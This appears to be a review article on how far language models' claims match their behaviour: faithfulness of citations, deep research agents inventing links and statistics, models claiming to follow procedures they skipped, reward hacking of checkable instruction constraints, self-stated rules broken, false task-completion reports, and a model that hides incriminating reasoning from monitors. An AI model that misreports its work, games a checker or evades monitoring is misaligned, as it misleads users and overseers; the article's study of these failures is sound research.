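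Van Dort and Heuss suggest that citing may run in parallel with answering and rely on shallow cues such as matching names. This would explain how a model could take a fact from one passage and cite another. But they studied only one model, and they identified the parts involved in citing in tests with one document at a time. They also didn't trace how the model produces its answers, so citing and answering may overlap more than they appear to.

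### Changing the fact instead

A better way to check whether an answer came from memory is to change the fact in the source, as in the Berlin and Bonn example. If the model keeps its original answer when no passage contains it any more, the answer must have come from memory, at least in the rerun.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this with numbers, mostly years. They looked for a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. After they changed the passages about *Smokey and the Bandit* to say 1952, Qwen2.5-7B still dated the film to 1977 and cited three passages for it. When they changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, the same model wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, so its citation was faithful even though the date was absurd.

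Qwen2.5-7B kept the original number in 35 of 426 cases (8.2%). Across six open models, the rate ranged from 1.2% for the smallest to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Answers from memory usually still included a citation. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of them did, about the same share as among answers that followed the passages.

This is the same Qwen model that Khan and Bhuyan used as their base, and 8.2% is fairly close to their 9% to 15% on Wikipedia-based questions. But neither paper ran both tests on the same claims, so the two rates may involve quite different answers.

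The measurement is sensitive to how the passages are altered. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a model could still read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The model also kept the original date more often when the false one was further off, in 16.3% of cases at 120 to 200 years compared with 4.6% at two to five years.

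A model may therefore give the true date because the new one is implausible, even if it relied on the passage before the change. Wallat and colleagues' condition allows for this, since a model may fall back on memory once its source becomes unreliable. In about a quarter of cases, the larger Qwen2.5-14B gave the date from the passages but added that it looked mistaken, as when it reported that the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as following the passages. The small date changes probably give the best estimate of how often a model ignores the passages, which is 4.6% for the 7B model and 8.5% for the 14B model.

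A simpler check is to ask the model the same question without any passages, but this shows only whether it could have answered from memory. A model that can answer without the passages is more likely to have used its memory, but Qwen2.5-7B still followed the altered passages in 191 of the 220 cases where it could produce the disputed number unaided.

*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced search agents' search engine with a language model that writes a document for every query. In one condition, the researchers told the model to put severe factual errors into every document. The agents still answered many questions about Wikipedia topics correctly, which the researchers attribute to memory. But the errors may not always have affected the answer itself, so some of the documents may still have contained it.

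Abbas and colleagues also tried automatic support checkers, which test whether a passage implies a sentence. The checkers did no better than chance at telling answers from memory apart from answers that followed the passages. The researchers suggest that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with it, which leaves nothing for a checker to flag. This is a good reason to expect checkers to fail with ordinary passages, but it doesn't explain this result, because in all 35 cases the cited passage no longer contained the number in the answer. A careful check should have caught the mismatch, so these checkers apparently failed at the more basic task of detecting wrong dates.

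The researchers changed every passage at once, so their method can show whether the model relied on the passages or on its memory, but not which passage it relied on. Testing a single citation would require changing or removing only the passage it points to.

### Citations in deep research reports

Deep research agents search the web many times and write long reports with dozens of citations. Researchers have only recently begun to check these citations at scale, and they mostly measure correctness, meaning whether the cited page supports the claim. The share of correct citations is still an upper limit on the share of faithful ones, because a page that doesn't support a claim can't be a faithful citation for it.

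Some of the cited pages appear never to have existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses in answers from ten now-outdated systems. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not load. Between 3% and 13% did not load and also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and the researchers count these as invented. A few may have been real, because the archive is incomplete.

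The two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses overall, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. The higher rate came from Google's agent, which invented 13.3% of its addresses and supplied nearly three quarters of the two agents' total. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the models with ordinary search.

Invented web addresses are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a tool for testing links and let it correct its own answers, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%.

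*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on investment research, describes one report that correctly gave the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys as $35 billion but cited a page that had never existed. Working links can also mislead. Another report stated that Britain's competition regulator had closed its investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but cited the government's own page on the case, which gives the closing date as 3 November. The page was real and on topic, but the report could not have got the February date by reading it correctly.

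*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 14 models. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But a judge found that the page supported the claim in only 39% of cases for GPT-5 Mini, the lowest rate of these models, and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, the highest.

More searching made things worse. The researchers varied the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make:

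| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Almost all the links worked and led to relevant pages, even at 150 calls. Onweller and colleagues think the models had too much material to keep straight.

The scoring may account for part of the fall. A citation at the end of a passage counts for all the uncited sentences before it, including any it wasn't meant to support. The judge also compares each sentence with one page at a time, so a sentence that combines facts from two pages can fail against both. A report based on 150 tool calls probably has more of these sentences than one based on two. The judge also marks uncertain cases as unsupported. The true share of supported claims is therefore probably somewhat higher, but scoring alone seems unlikely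 to explain GPT-5.4's fall from 79% to 17%.

### Where the errors enter

A final report doesn't show how a citation went wrong, so some researchers examine the log of the agent's steps. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) classifies a claim as fabricated if nothing in the log supports it. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) labels errors step by step, with separate categories for misuse of a source, unsupported commitments and mistakes in verifying a source.

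Many deep research systems use several models in sequence. Searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone. They examined reports from three open systems. Of the sentences that needed a citation, only 58.7% had one that supported them in reports from Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in those from MS-Agent and 7.1% in those from TrajectoryKit.

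To locate an error, they start from a faulty sentence in the report and look at what the orchestrator had received. A judge model searches that input for text that supports the sentence, then checks whether the right citations came along with it. This can reveal four kinds of mistake:

- Nothing in the input fully supports the sentence.
- The input supports it, but only with text that had no citation.
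- The input had citations, but the orchestrator dropped them.
- The orchestrator kept some of the citations but not enough to support the sentence.

If the orchestrator made none of these mistakes, the researchers repeat the check on whichever model wrote the supporting text. On a sample of 50 sentences, the method's results matched human annotators' judgments 76% of the time.

In AI-Q, the method traced 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the orchestrator. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation problems. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of a source. More seriously, the orchestrator in TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, repeatedly made up precise statistics and attributed them to real sources that don't contain them.

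The 84.7% is surprising at first, because AI-Q's orchestrator made mistakes in 30.9% of its sentences and its researchers in 70.8% of theirs. One reason is that many of the researchers' sentences never reach the report. Another is that the search begins with the orchestrator and stops at the first mistake, so if a researcher leaves out a citation and the orchestrator repeats the uncited fact, the search attributes the mistake to the orchestrator. This is useful for deciding where to intervene, but it understates how much goes wrong earlier.

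Steps that dealt with one document at a time were the most reliable. MS-Agent's summaries of single pages contained mistakes in 0.9% of sentences, and 3.8% of AI-Q's extracts from single pages were faulty. When AI-Q's searchers summarized all the results of a query together, the rate was 62.0%.

Based on these findings, Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 research questions. In one, they gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes. In the other, they told it not to use information without citations. Each change raised the share of properly supported sentences from about 64.5% to just under 70%. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the gain could be partly luck. The extracts' improvement in citation precision, the share of citations that were appropriate, is more convincing, at 94.1% compared with 87.6%.

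Reading the pages directly probably makes an orchestrator depend on them more, but these scores can't confirm that, because an orchestrator that wrote a sentence from memory and then found an extract to match it would score just as well.

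## Claims to have followed instructions

The runner asked for a summary of under 120 words. An assistant can restate that limit ("here is your summary in under 120 words"), claim to have met it ("I've kept this short"), or write fewer than 120 words. The showy reply restated the limit and claimed to have met it, but exceeded it.

When an assistant claims to have followed an instruction or promises to follow it, the user may rely on that instead of checking. An assistant that only restates the instruction makes no such commitment. Users can check fairly easily whether the assistant followed instructions about the result, such as its length, format or language, by looking at the text.

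Instructions about the procedure are different, because the text may not show whether the assistant followed them. Suppose she had told the assistant to read all 30 pages before writing. One assistant might do that while another reads only the opening summary, and both could produce the same text, ending with "I read the whole report". She would need a log of their tool calls to tell them apart. Some procedures leave partial traces. If a summary includes the tablet trial, the assistant probably got as far as page 19, but it may not have read page 20.

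### Comparing promises with logs

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, compared what six models said about their procedure with what their logs recorded. In the main experiment, each model had 50 files to check. It could open them one at a time or use a batch tool that handled many at once. Shin defines the compliance gap as

gap = verbal compliance rate − actual compliance rate

The verbal rate is the share of sessions in which the model claims in its text to follow the user's procedure, and the actual rate is the share in which the log shows that it did. The gap is the verbal rate minus the actual rate, so it is 100 points if the model always claims to follow the procedure and never does, and negative if the model follows the procedure more often than it claims to.

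Shin varied the wording of the request and ran ten sessions for each model and wording. The table gives the percentage of files that the models opened individually.

| Model | "Check these files" | "Do NOT batch read" | "As a senior auditor" | "Deadline tomorrow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 31 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 93 | 60 | 70 |
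| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 62 | 48 |

With the plainest wording, no model opened files individually in any of the 60 sessions, although the six models together agreed to do so in at least 90% of them. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed all ten times, so the gap between its rates of agreement and compliance was 100 percentage points.

Other procedures produced very different results:

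| Procedure | Average compliance | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% | 0% |
| Find personal data, mask it, then analyze | 4% | 0–12% |
| Read three sources individually, compare them, then decide | 20% | 0–100% |
| Read a file, report the findings, then go on | 63% | 0–100% |
| Record a reason for each decision | 97% | 88–100% |

Shin attributes the pattern to training. Raters like detailed, helpful text, so models learn to give reasons, but nobody rewards them for masking data before they analyze it. He didn't measure any rewards, so this is a conjecture. The order of the table also fits the distinction between instructions about results and instructions about procedures. Reasons and interim findings appear in the text the user reads, so "record a reason for each decision" is nearly an instruction about the result. Masking personal data first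 may leave no sign in the final analysis.

The masking task had no batch tool, so the availability of a shortcut can't explain everything, but it does seem to explain much of how the models handled the file-reading task. When Shin removed the batch tools in tests of three models, the share of files opened individually rose from 0% to 74.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini reached 100%, as one might expect with no other way to read the files. Llama reached only 24%, so it presumably left most of them unread.

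A single message correcting the model also worked in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it with the plain wording. Training was less successful in a small pilot, where he fine-tuned two small open models on examples of correct behavior. The models chose the right tool more often but never finished the procedure.

### What the 0% measures

The main result depends on what the models had been told. Shin's label for the plainest wording is "check these files", which doesn't require opening them one by one. If that was the whole instruction, a batch tool was a sensible way to follow it, and a model that answered "yes" didn't break a promise.

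The label may instead describe only the framing around a fuller request. Shin's verbal compliance rate presupposes that the user gave a procedure, and he describes Claude Sonnet 4 as agreeing to it and then bypassing it. But the paper doesn't print the full prompts. It is also unclear why "deadline tomorrow", which is a reason to hurry, would raise the same model's compliance from 0% to 100%. On average, mentioning a deadline raised compliance more than forbidding batch reading did. The success of the correction message doesn't show whether the model had already been given the procedure, because the message would work either way.

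The column for "do NOT batch read" is better evidence, because that wording contains an instruction about procedure. Four models opened at least 90% of the files individually, while GPT-4o opened none and Llama opened 10%. So some models disregarded an explicit ban, but the headline result that every model failed appears only with the other wording, which may not contain such an instruction.

Shin, the paper's only author, tested six models from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. *OctoBench* (2026), a test of coding agents published four months before Shin's paper, already scored compliance with rules from records of the agents' actions, although Shin writes that no earlier benchmark measured whether an AI followed the user's procedure. Models complied 97% of the time on the task of recording reasons for an audit trail, yet Shin lists audit trails among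 the legally required procedures that models most often skip.

### Does training make the gap inevitable?

Shin supports the experiments with two theorems. The first is meant to show that training on text alone makes a positive gap inevitable. It has three main premises:

- The user's benefit depends on what the assistant does.
- The reward depends only on what it writes.
- The same text can accompany different behavior.

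Suppose two assistants write "I have read each file", but one read them all and the other used a batch tool. If only the text is graded, both earn the same reward, though the user is better off with the one that read the files. So an assistant may earn the highest possible reward and still serve the user less well than another with the same reward. This part of the argument is sound, and it explains why grading only the text can't reliably teach a procedure.

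The gap can be negative under these premises. Suppose the reward doesn't depend on remarks about procedure, and an assistant follows the procedure in 90 of 100 sessions but says so in only 80. An assistant that followed it in all 100 would earn the same reward and serve the user better. The premises hold, and the gap between claimed and actual compliance is 80 − 90 = −10 percentage points.

The last step of Shin's proof avoids this by adding the claim that training pushes the rate of promises towards 100%, while easy shortcuts keep actual compliance lower. That may well happen, but a claim about the results of training needs its own evidence. If the assistant makes the promise in every session, any uncertainty about whether it keeps the promise produces a positive gap. But one broken promise in a thousand would be enough to do this, so the theorem can't explain a gap of 100 points.

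The premise about rewards also depends on the developers, who can grade the log as well as the text. Shin accepts that his theorem doesn't cover such training, so "inevitable" applies only to models whose developers grade the final text and ignore the log. The behavior isn't unique to AI either, since Shin cites audits of surgical checklists with a gap of 96.5 points.

### Can a reader detect a false claim?

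The second theorem concerns detection. Let *Y* be the text and *B* the behavior. Shin defines a residual

*D* = *B* − E[*B* | *Y*]

where E[*B* | *Y*] is the best prediction of the behavior from the text. He then applies the data processing inequality, a result in information theory which states that processing a signal can't add information to it. A rater who sees only the text can't learn more about the behavior than the text contains. If two sessions have identical texts and different logs, no rater can tell them apart, however careful.

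That is correct, but it leaves open how much of the behavior the text does predict. The residual is by definition the part it fails to predict. Suppose half of all replies give a specific finding from every file and half make general remarks. Suppose also that the assistant followed the procedure in 80% of the detailed replies and 20% of the vague ones. A rater who goes by the level of detail will be right 80% of the time, but she can't identify the exceptions.

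Shin's proof rules out this example by assuming that the residual is statistically independent of the text. With compliance coded as 1 and non-compliance as 0, the residual is 0.2 or −0.8 for a detailed reply and 0.8 or −0.2 for a vague one, so it depends on the text. As long as some uncertainty remains, independence would require compliance to be equally likely whatever the reply says, so the proof in effect assumes its conclusion.

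Shin also equates the residual with the compliance gap, but they can't be the same quantity. The residual averages zero by construction, while the gap can be as high as 100 points.

Shin offers an experiment with human raters as confirmation. Ten volunteers read the text of 29 matched pairs of sessions and judged whether the compliance was genuine, false or partial. Shin left one rater out of the main result for having information about the tools. The other nine barely agreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. By majority verdict, they recognized none of the 15 compliant sessions.

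Shin takes this as a sign that the text held no information. But if the most common of three labels counts as the verdict, random guessing should get about five of the 15 right. Getting none right suggests that the raters shared a bias against believing the model. Distrust of honest claims is a real problem for oversight, but a different one from a lack of information in the text.

Six language models judged the same 29 items and averaged between 40% and 53% correct, with a best score of 60%. Shin compares this with a chance level of 33%, which would mean that the text reveals something, but that baseline is too low. If 15 of the 29 items were compliant, a judge that answered "genuine" every time would score 52%, and the best judge beat that by only two or three items. These results are too weak to show whether text is useful for detecting false claims. Scoring from the logs was at least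 95% accurate, so the log is the better source when it is available.

### Meeting the constraint and missing the request

Instructions about the result seem safer, because a program can check them and give no credit for a false claim. But checking only the constraint creates another problem, which *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studied with IFBench, an existing test that adds checkable constraints to ordinary requests.

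In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro received only the request and gave a full explanation, which three judge models rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the researchers added a requirement to include exactly five numbers, the model replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4." The judges gave this 2.00, but the program gave it full marks.

This is the reverse of mentioning an instruction without using it. The model never mentioned the constraint but certainly used it, since adding it changed the reply completely. The model neglected the question instead. Across the leading models that Yoon and colleagues tested, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers, although all the models they compared answered well when the requests had no constraints.

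Training on the program's verdicts makes this worse. The researchers trained five configurations of small open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and averaged the results:

| | Constraints satisfied (0–100) | Quality of the answer (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| After training on the program's verdict | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| After training with the corrected reward | 34.64 | 4.59 |

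One request was to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. After ordinary training, the model's entire answer was "config". Another request was to explain relativistic speed and end every sentence with an emoji. Before training, the model wrote ten sentences of explanation and then added "Every sentence ends with an emoji". After training, it wrote one sentence of explanation, followed by the same announcement.

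A judge model produced the quality scores, and judge models tend to favor longer answers. This bias may exaggerate the fall in quality, but it can't fully explain the fall when the answer is a single word. Some loss of quality is also reasonable when a constraint is awkward, but the loss is harder to excuse in replies that met the constraint both before and after training, where quality still fell by 1.26 points on average.

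Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to a missing term. For a request *x*, a constraint *c* and a reply *y*, Bayes' rule gives

log p(*y* | *x*, *c*) = log p(*c* | *x*, *y*) + log p(*y* | *x*) + constant

The first term on the right measures whether the reply meets the constraint, and the reward uses the program's verdict as a proxy for it. The second measures how natural the reply would be as an answer to the request alone. The reward omits this term, so training can lower it to increase the reward. "Config" meets the constraint but is a very unlikely answer to someone who wants the code explained.

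Adding the second term to the reward as a fix created a new way to cheat. A small model trained this way filled its answers with predictable repetition. Their average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, while their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

The researchers' method, called CALIF, therefore rewards a moderate likelihood instead of the highest possible one. Before training begins, the original model writes one reply to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. The researchers then calculate how likely each reply is as an answer to the request alone, as an average log-probability per token. Call these values ℓ₀ for the constrained reply and ℓ₁ for the unconstrained one. If *v* is the share of constraints that a new reply meets and ℓ is its own likelihood, the reward is

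- *v* if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- *v* + 0.1 if ℓ lies between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and *v* is above zero
- 0 if ℓ is above ℓ₁

A reply of five bare numbers would probably fall below ℓ₀. It would still earn 1 for meeting its constraint, while a real answer that also met it could earn 1.1. Because this kind of training compares several replies to the same prompt, the extra 0.1 can separate replies that all pass the check.

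CALIF preserved the quality of the answers, but constraint satisfaction rose by 7.66 points instead of 17.95. A simpler remedy, penalizing the model more heavily for drifting from its starting point, did worse. With a penalty strong enough to preserve quality in the smallest model, constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00. On three other tests, whose rubrics cover both the constraints and the answer, CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while ordinary training beat them in 14.

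The method assumes that the original model already answers requests reasonably well, because that model's replies set the limits. It also measures how plausible an answer is according to the model, so a fluent answer with false facts could still earn the bonus.

### Rules that models state for themselves

Assistants also make claims about rules that appear nowhere in the conversation, such as "I never help with that". In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to describe their safety policies for 45 categories of potentially harmful requests. For each category, a model had to say when it would refuse, when it would comply, and whether the framing of the request mattered. A judge model sorted the answers into absolute refusals, rules with exceptions, rules that also depend on framing, and answers too vague to test. Mittal then sent test prompts in new conversations,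 without reminding the models of their stated rules, and compared the responses with what the rules predicted.

DeepSeek-V3.1 stated that it would always refuse requests for religious proselytizing. When a prompt asked for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism as the ultimate path to enlightenment, the model began its reply with "Of course" and wrote the post. It broke its rule on all ten prompts in that category.

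An overall consistency score of 1 means that a model always did what its rules predicted. The scores were 0.80 for o4-mini, 0.55 for GPT-4.1, 0.29 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.25 for Llama-3.3-70B. The score for o4-mini leaves out 13 categories in which it gave no testable policy, often because it refused to describe one. Counting those against it lowers its score to 0.57, about the same as GPT-4.1's.

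These scores are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they seem, because they may mostly reflect how often each model refuses. The clearly harmful prompts produced every recorded violation, and for those prompts the scoring predicts a refusal whichever type of testable rule the model stated. A model that refused everything would therefore score well even if it had described its policy badly.

Many of the prompts were also rewordings, including translations and misspellings. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the originals and 23% of the rewordings. The grading may explain some of this drop. The first grading step looked for 48 refusal phrases and counted a substantial reply without any of them as compliance, so it could have missed a refusal in Chinese.

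Mittal describes the judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, as external to the four models, although it is one of them. A second judge agreed with 86.7% of its classifications of the rules, and with 95.6% of those for DeepSeek's own rules, so bias toward itself is probably not a serious problem. The questions may be a bigger problem, since they pressed the models for precise rules and may have led them to make more absolute statements than they otherwise would. Mittal notes that the audit tests the policies models declare, not their internal processes.

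The broken promise about proselytizing was an inaccurate self-description rather than a failure to use the context, because the rule wasn't in the context when the model wrote the post. Users learn more about what an assistant will refuse by trying a few requests than by asking about its policy.

### Reports of finished work

For people who give agents long tasks, the most harmful false claim is probably that the work is done. A coding agent may report that all tests pass when it never ran them, and the user may not find out until the program fails. AI labs now look for this behavior and report on it in system cards, the documents they publish about testing new models.

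In June 2026, Anthropic released a card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Digital Applied (2026), the card gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a blog post about the same card, describes recurring failures that the card documents from 886 real sessions of everyday use inside the company. In these failures, Mythos 5 skipped very easy checks and presented guesses as facts. Both accounts can be right, because a test with a fixed task and a collection of failures from real work measure different things. The model may summarize its code honestly in most tests and still tell a user that something works without having checked.

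The next version seems to have improved in this respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have completed a task. But it is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, so the improvement doesn't imply greater honesty in general. When a system prompt asks it to assert something it knows to be false, it complies more often if it judges the harm to be low.

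OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. That is encouraging, but the figure combines many kinds of misbehavior, so false completion claims may not have fallen by the same amount.

OpenAI also found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. A monitor may therefore find no admission in the reasoning that the agent skipped the tests, but the tool log would still show whether the tests ran.

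## Mentions of personal details that change nothing in the answer

A remark such as "since you're training for a marathon" is harder to check than an assistant's report that it finished a task, because a tool log doesn't show whether a stored fact about the user affected the advice.

To personalize a reply, an assistant has to decide what is true of the user, whether it matters for this request, and how it should shape the reply. Suppose the runner asks which headphones to buy. She is training for a marathon, which matters because she will sweat and needs headphones that stay in place. The assistant may get the first two decisions right and open with "Since you're training for a marathon", but then skip the third and list the five bestsellers it recommends to everyone.

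*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) uses the term "mechanical attribute invocation" for mentioning a personal detail without meaningfully adapting the answer to it, as when a reply begins "Given your interest in machine learning..." and continues with generic advice. If the user had asked how to learn Spanish, that advice might be to use a vocabulary app and practice for 20 minutes a day. A reply that used the interest might suggest Spanish lectures on neural networks, though the user may not want those.

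Most earlier tests of personalization relied on invented users. Zhang and colleagues tested all three decisions with real conversations and human raters.

### What is true of the user

The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats with ChatGPT. The researchers grouped them by scrambled internet address, so two people who shared a connection could count as one user. Their final dataset contains 550 conversations from 50 users.

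Llama-3.3-70B extracted lasting facts about each user from the chats. Three paid raters then judged 1,983 of these facts, some from real users and some from the invented users of earlier tests. They found problems with an additional 22% of the facts when the conversations were real.

More than half of the doubtful facts (53.9%) were overgeneralizations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user "is learning French". In another 16.1%, the model mistook details of the task for facts about the user, as when it inferred five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter. An assistant that later writes "with your marketing background" is repeating that error.

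These errors seem fairly easy to reduce. The researchers trained a small classifier to flag unsupported facts and had the model revise them. In a test on 250 facts, the share that raters accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

### What matters for the request

For the second decision, the researchers paired facts about users with 41 requests from an existing collection. Three raters and five models judged 3,969 pairs, counting a fact as irrelevant only if the reply would be the same without it.

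Each rater marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. More than 60% of the facts the models selected were irrelevant according to most raters. The models agreed with each other more than the raters did (average kappa of 0.60 compared with 0.43), but agreement between models and raters was only 0.30. A second model marking a fact as relevant is therefore poor evidence that a person would.

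The instructions may have widened the gap because they counted an explicit mention as an effect on the reply. A model can work almost any fact into a reply, so by that standard almost any fact could be relevant. For example, the small model Qwen3-4B treated "the user is a creative individual" as relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music, reasoning that the answer could connect to creative processes.

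The 20% figure also depends on how the researchers chose the pairs and the raters. They removed combinations of user and request in which Llama found fewer than two potentially relevant facts, which probably raised the figure. Of seven trial raters, they dropped two whose answers differed sharply from the others', and they picked the final three partly for their agreement with each other. Other raters might have accepted more facts, but they would have had to accept at least twice as many to match the models.

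Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the raters' majority verdict. The raters considered 61% of the trained model's selections relevant, up from 27% before training. In the music example, the trained model identified the question as a request for a basic definition and did not select the fact about creativity.

The selector became more accurate, but it also chose far fewer facts. The published scores imply that the share it selected fell from about 63% to about 19%, and it now missed a third of the facts the raters wanted. The test was also small. The split the researchers describe for a similar classifier leaves only five requests for testing, so the selector may do worse on other kinds of request.

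### How the fact should shape the reply

In the last stage, the models received only facts that most raters had marked as relevant, so a poor reply couldn't result from a poor selection of facts. For each request, the three raters saw a generic reply and a personalized one in random order. They scored the pair once for each fact, from 1 (strongly prefer the generic reply) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalized one), for a total of 1,101 ratings.

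In 54.6% of cases, the personalized reply was equal to or worse than the generic one. The average rating was 3.18, slightly above the neutral score of 3. Personalization made replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly better, but it made those from two open models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, slightly worse.

The raters scored only which reply they preferred, so the 54.6% doesn't measure how often a reply mentions a personal detail without using it. A personalized reply can differ greatly from the generic one and still be no better. The raters also didn't know the users, and someone who has never run a marathon may not see why a runner would care about the fit of her headphones. Zhang and colleagues agree that the user should ideally be the judge.

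### Do judges reward the mention?

The five models also rated the replies:

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with the raters' average |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.18 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

Every model overestimated how much personalization helped. Llama, an open model, gave the most inflated scores but also had the highest correlation with people in Zhang and colleagues' results. They nevertheless write that open models correlated very weakly with people and that proprietary models did better.

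The raters' disagreement with each other limits how high these correlations can go. Any two raters' scores correlated at only about 0.33. Scores from a fourth person who agreed with the three as well as they agreed with each other would correlate with their average at roughly 0.44, and the best judges' scores are not far below that.

To see whether judges favor visible personalization, the researchers had GPT-5.4 pick out the replies that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user. They then calculated, for each judge,

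gap = average rating with an explicit mention − average rating without one

The gap was +0.03 for people, −0.07 for GPT-5.4 and −0.39 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Several of the open models gave noticeably higher ratings to replies with a mention.

Models that mentioned facts more often in their own replies also tended to reward mentions more as judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This suggests that a model may carry its writing habits into its judging, but the correlation is based on only five models. Of the 120 ways to order five items, ten give a correlation of at least 0.90 in either direction, so chance alone would produce one this strong about 8% of the time, while the paper gives a p-value of 0.04.

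Claude was the only judge that significantly penalized mentions. Zhang and colleagues consider the penalty too strong, since people showed almost no preference. But the replies with and without mentions were written separately, often by different models. Only 5% of Claude's own replies contained mentions, so as a judge it may have been favoring its own style or some other quality of the replies without them.

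The gaps also combine useful mentions with empty ones. Raters may have liked a mention when the advice fitted it and disliked it when it changed nothing in the answer, and these effects would average out to about zero. To measure the effect of the mention alone, a researcher would have to add it to a reply and leave the rest unchanged.

### An idle remark or a worse answer

Over-personalization means bringing in facts about the user where they are irrelevant, repetitive or unwelcome. Sometimes the assistant mentions a fact without using it, as when the runner asks how to reset her router and the assistant also wishes her luck with the marathon, which takes her an extra second to read. The term also covers cases where the assistant uses the fact and makes the answer worse, such as by telling her to postpone the reset until after her long run.

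*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants audio to help them fall asleep. The assistant has stored that the user likes music with a strong rhythm, so it recommends fast tracks. It has used the preference, perhaps without mentioning it, but ignoring it would have been better.

Their benchmark, RPEval, asks models to decide whether a stored preference should be ignored, support the answer alongside general suggestions, or dominate it. People and models judged one preference at a time, and the table gives the percentage they classified correctly:

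| | Should ignore | Should support | Should dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86 | 100 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 78 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 34 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 58 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 84 | 24 |

The models did badly at ignoring irrelevant preferences, even though the prompt told them to consider whether each preference applied. When the context contained three to eight irrelevant ones, people rejected all of them in 75% of cases, while GPT-5 never did.

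Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. GPT-5 was worse at this than GPT-4.1, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst when there was only one preference to judge. Four models are also too few to establish a trend.

When the models wrote full replies, a judge scored five kinds of error separately. One, "verbose generation", includes needless restatement of preferences and is the closest of the five to an idle mention. Another, the "filter bubble", is a reply that offers only suggestions matching the preference when general ones would also be appropriate. Filter bubbles were common, as were replies that mixed personal and general suggestions when the user needed only one kind. Replies that wrongly ignored a preference were rare.

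The researchers attribute these failures mainly to attraction bias, a tendency of models to repeat words and styles already in the context. In one example, a user wants a gift for a cat, and an unrelated stored preference contains words such as "reunion" and "lively". These words become more probable in the reply, which drifts towards a party. The same tendency could lead a model to copy a word into its greeting, which is an idle mention, or into a recommendation, which can change what the user buys.

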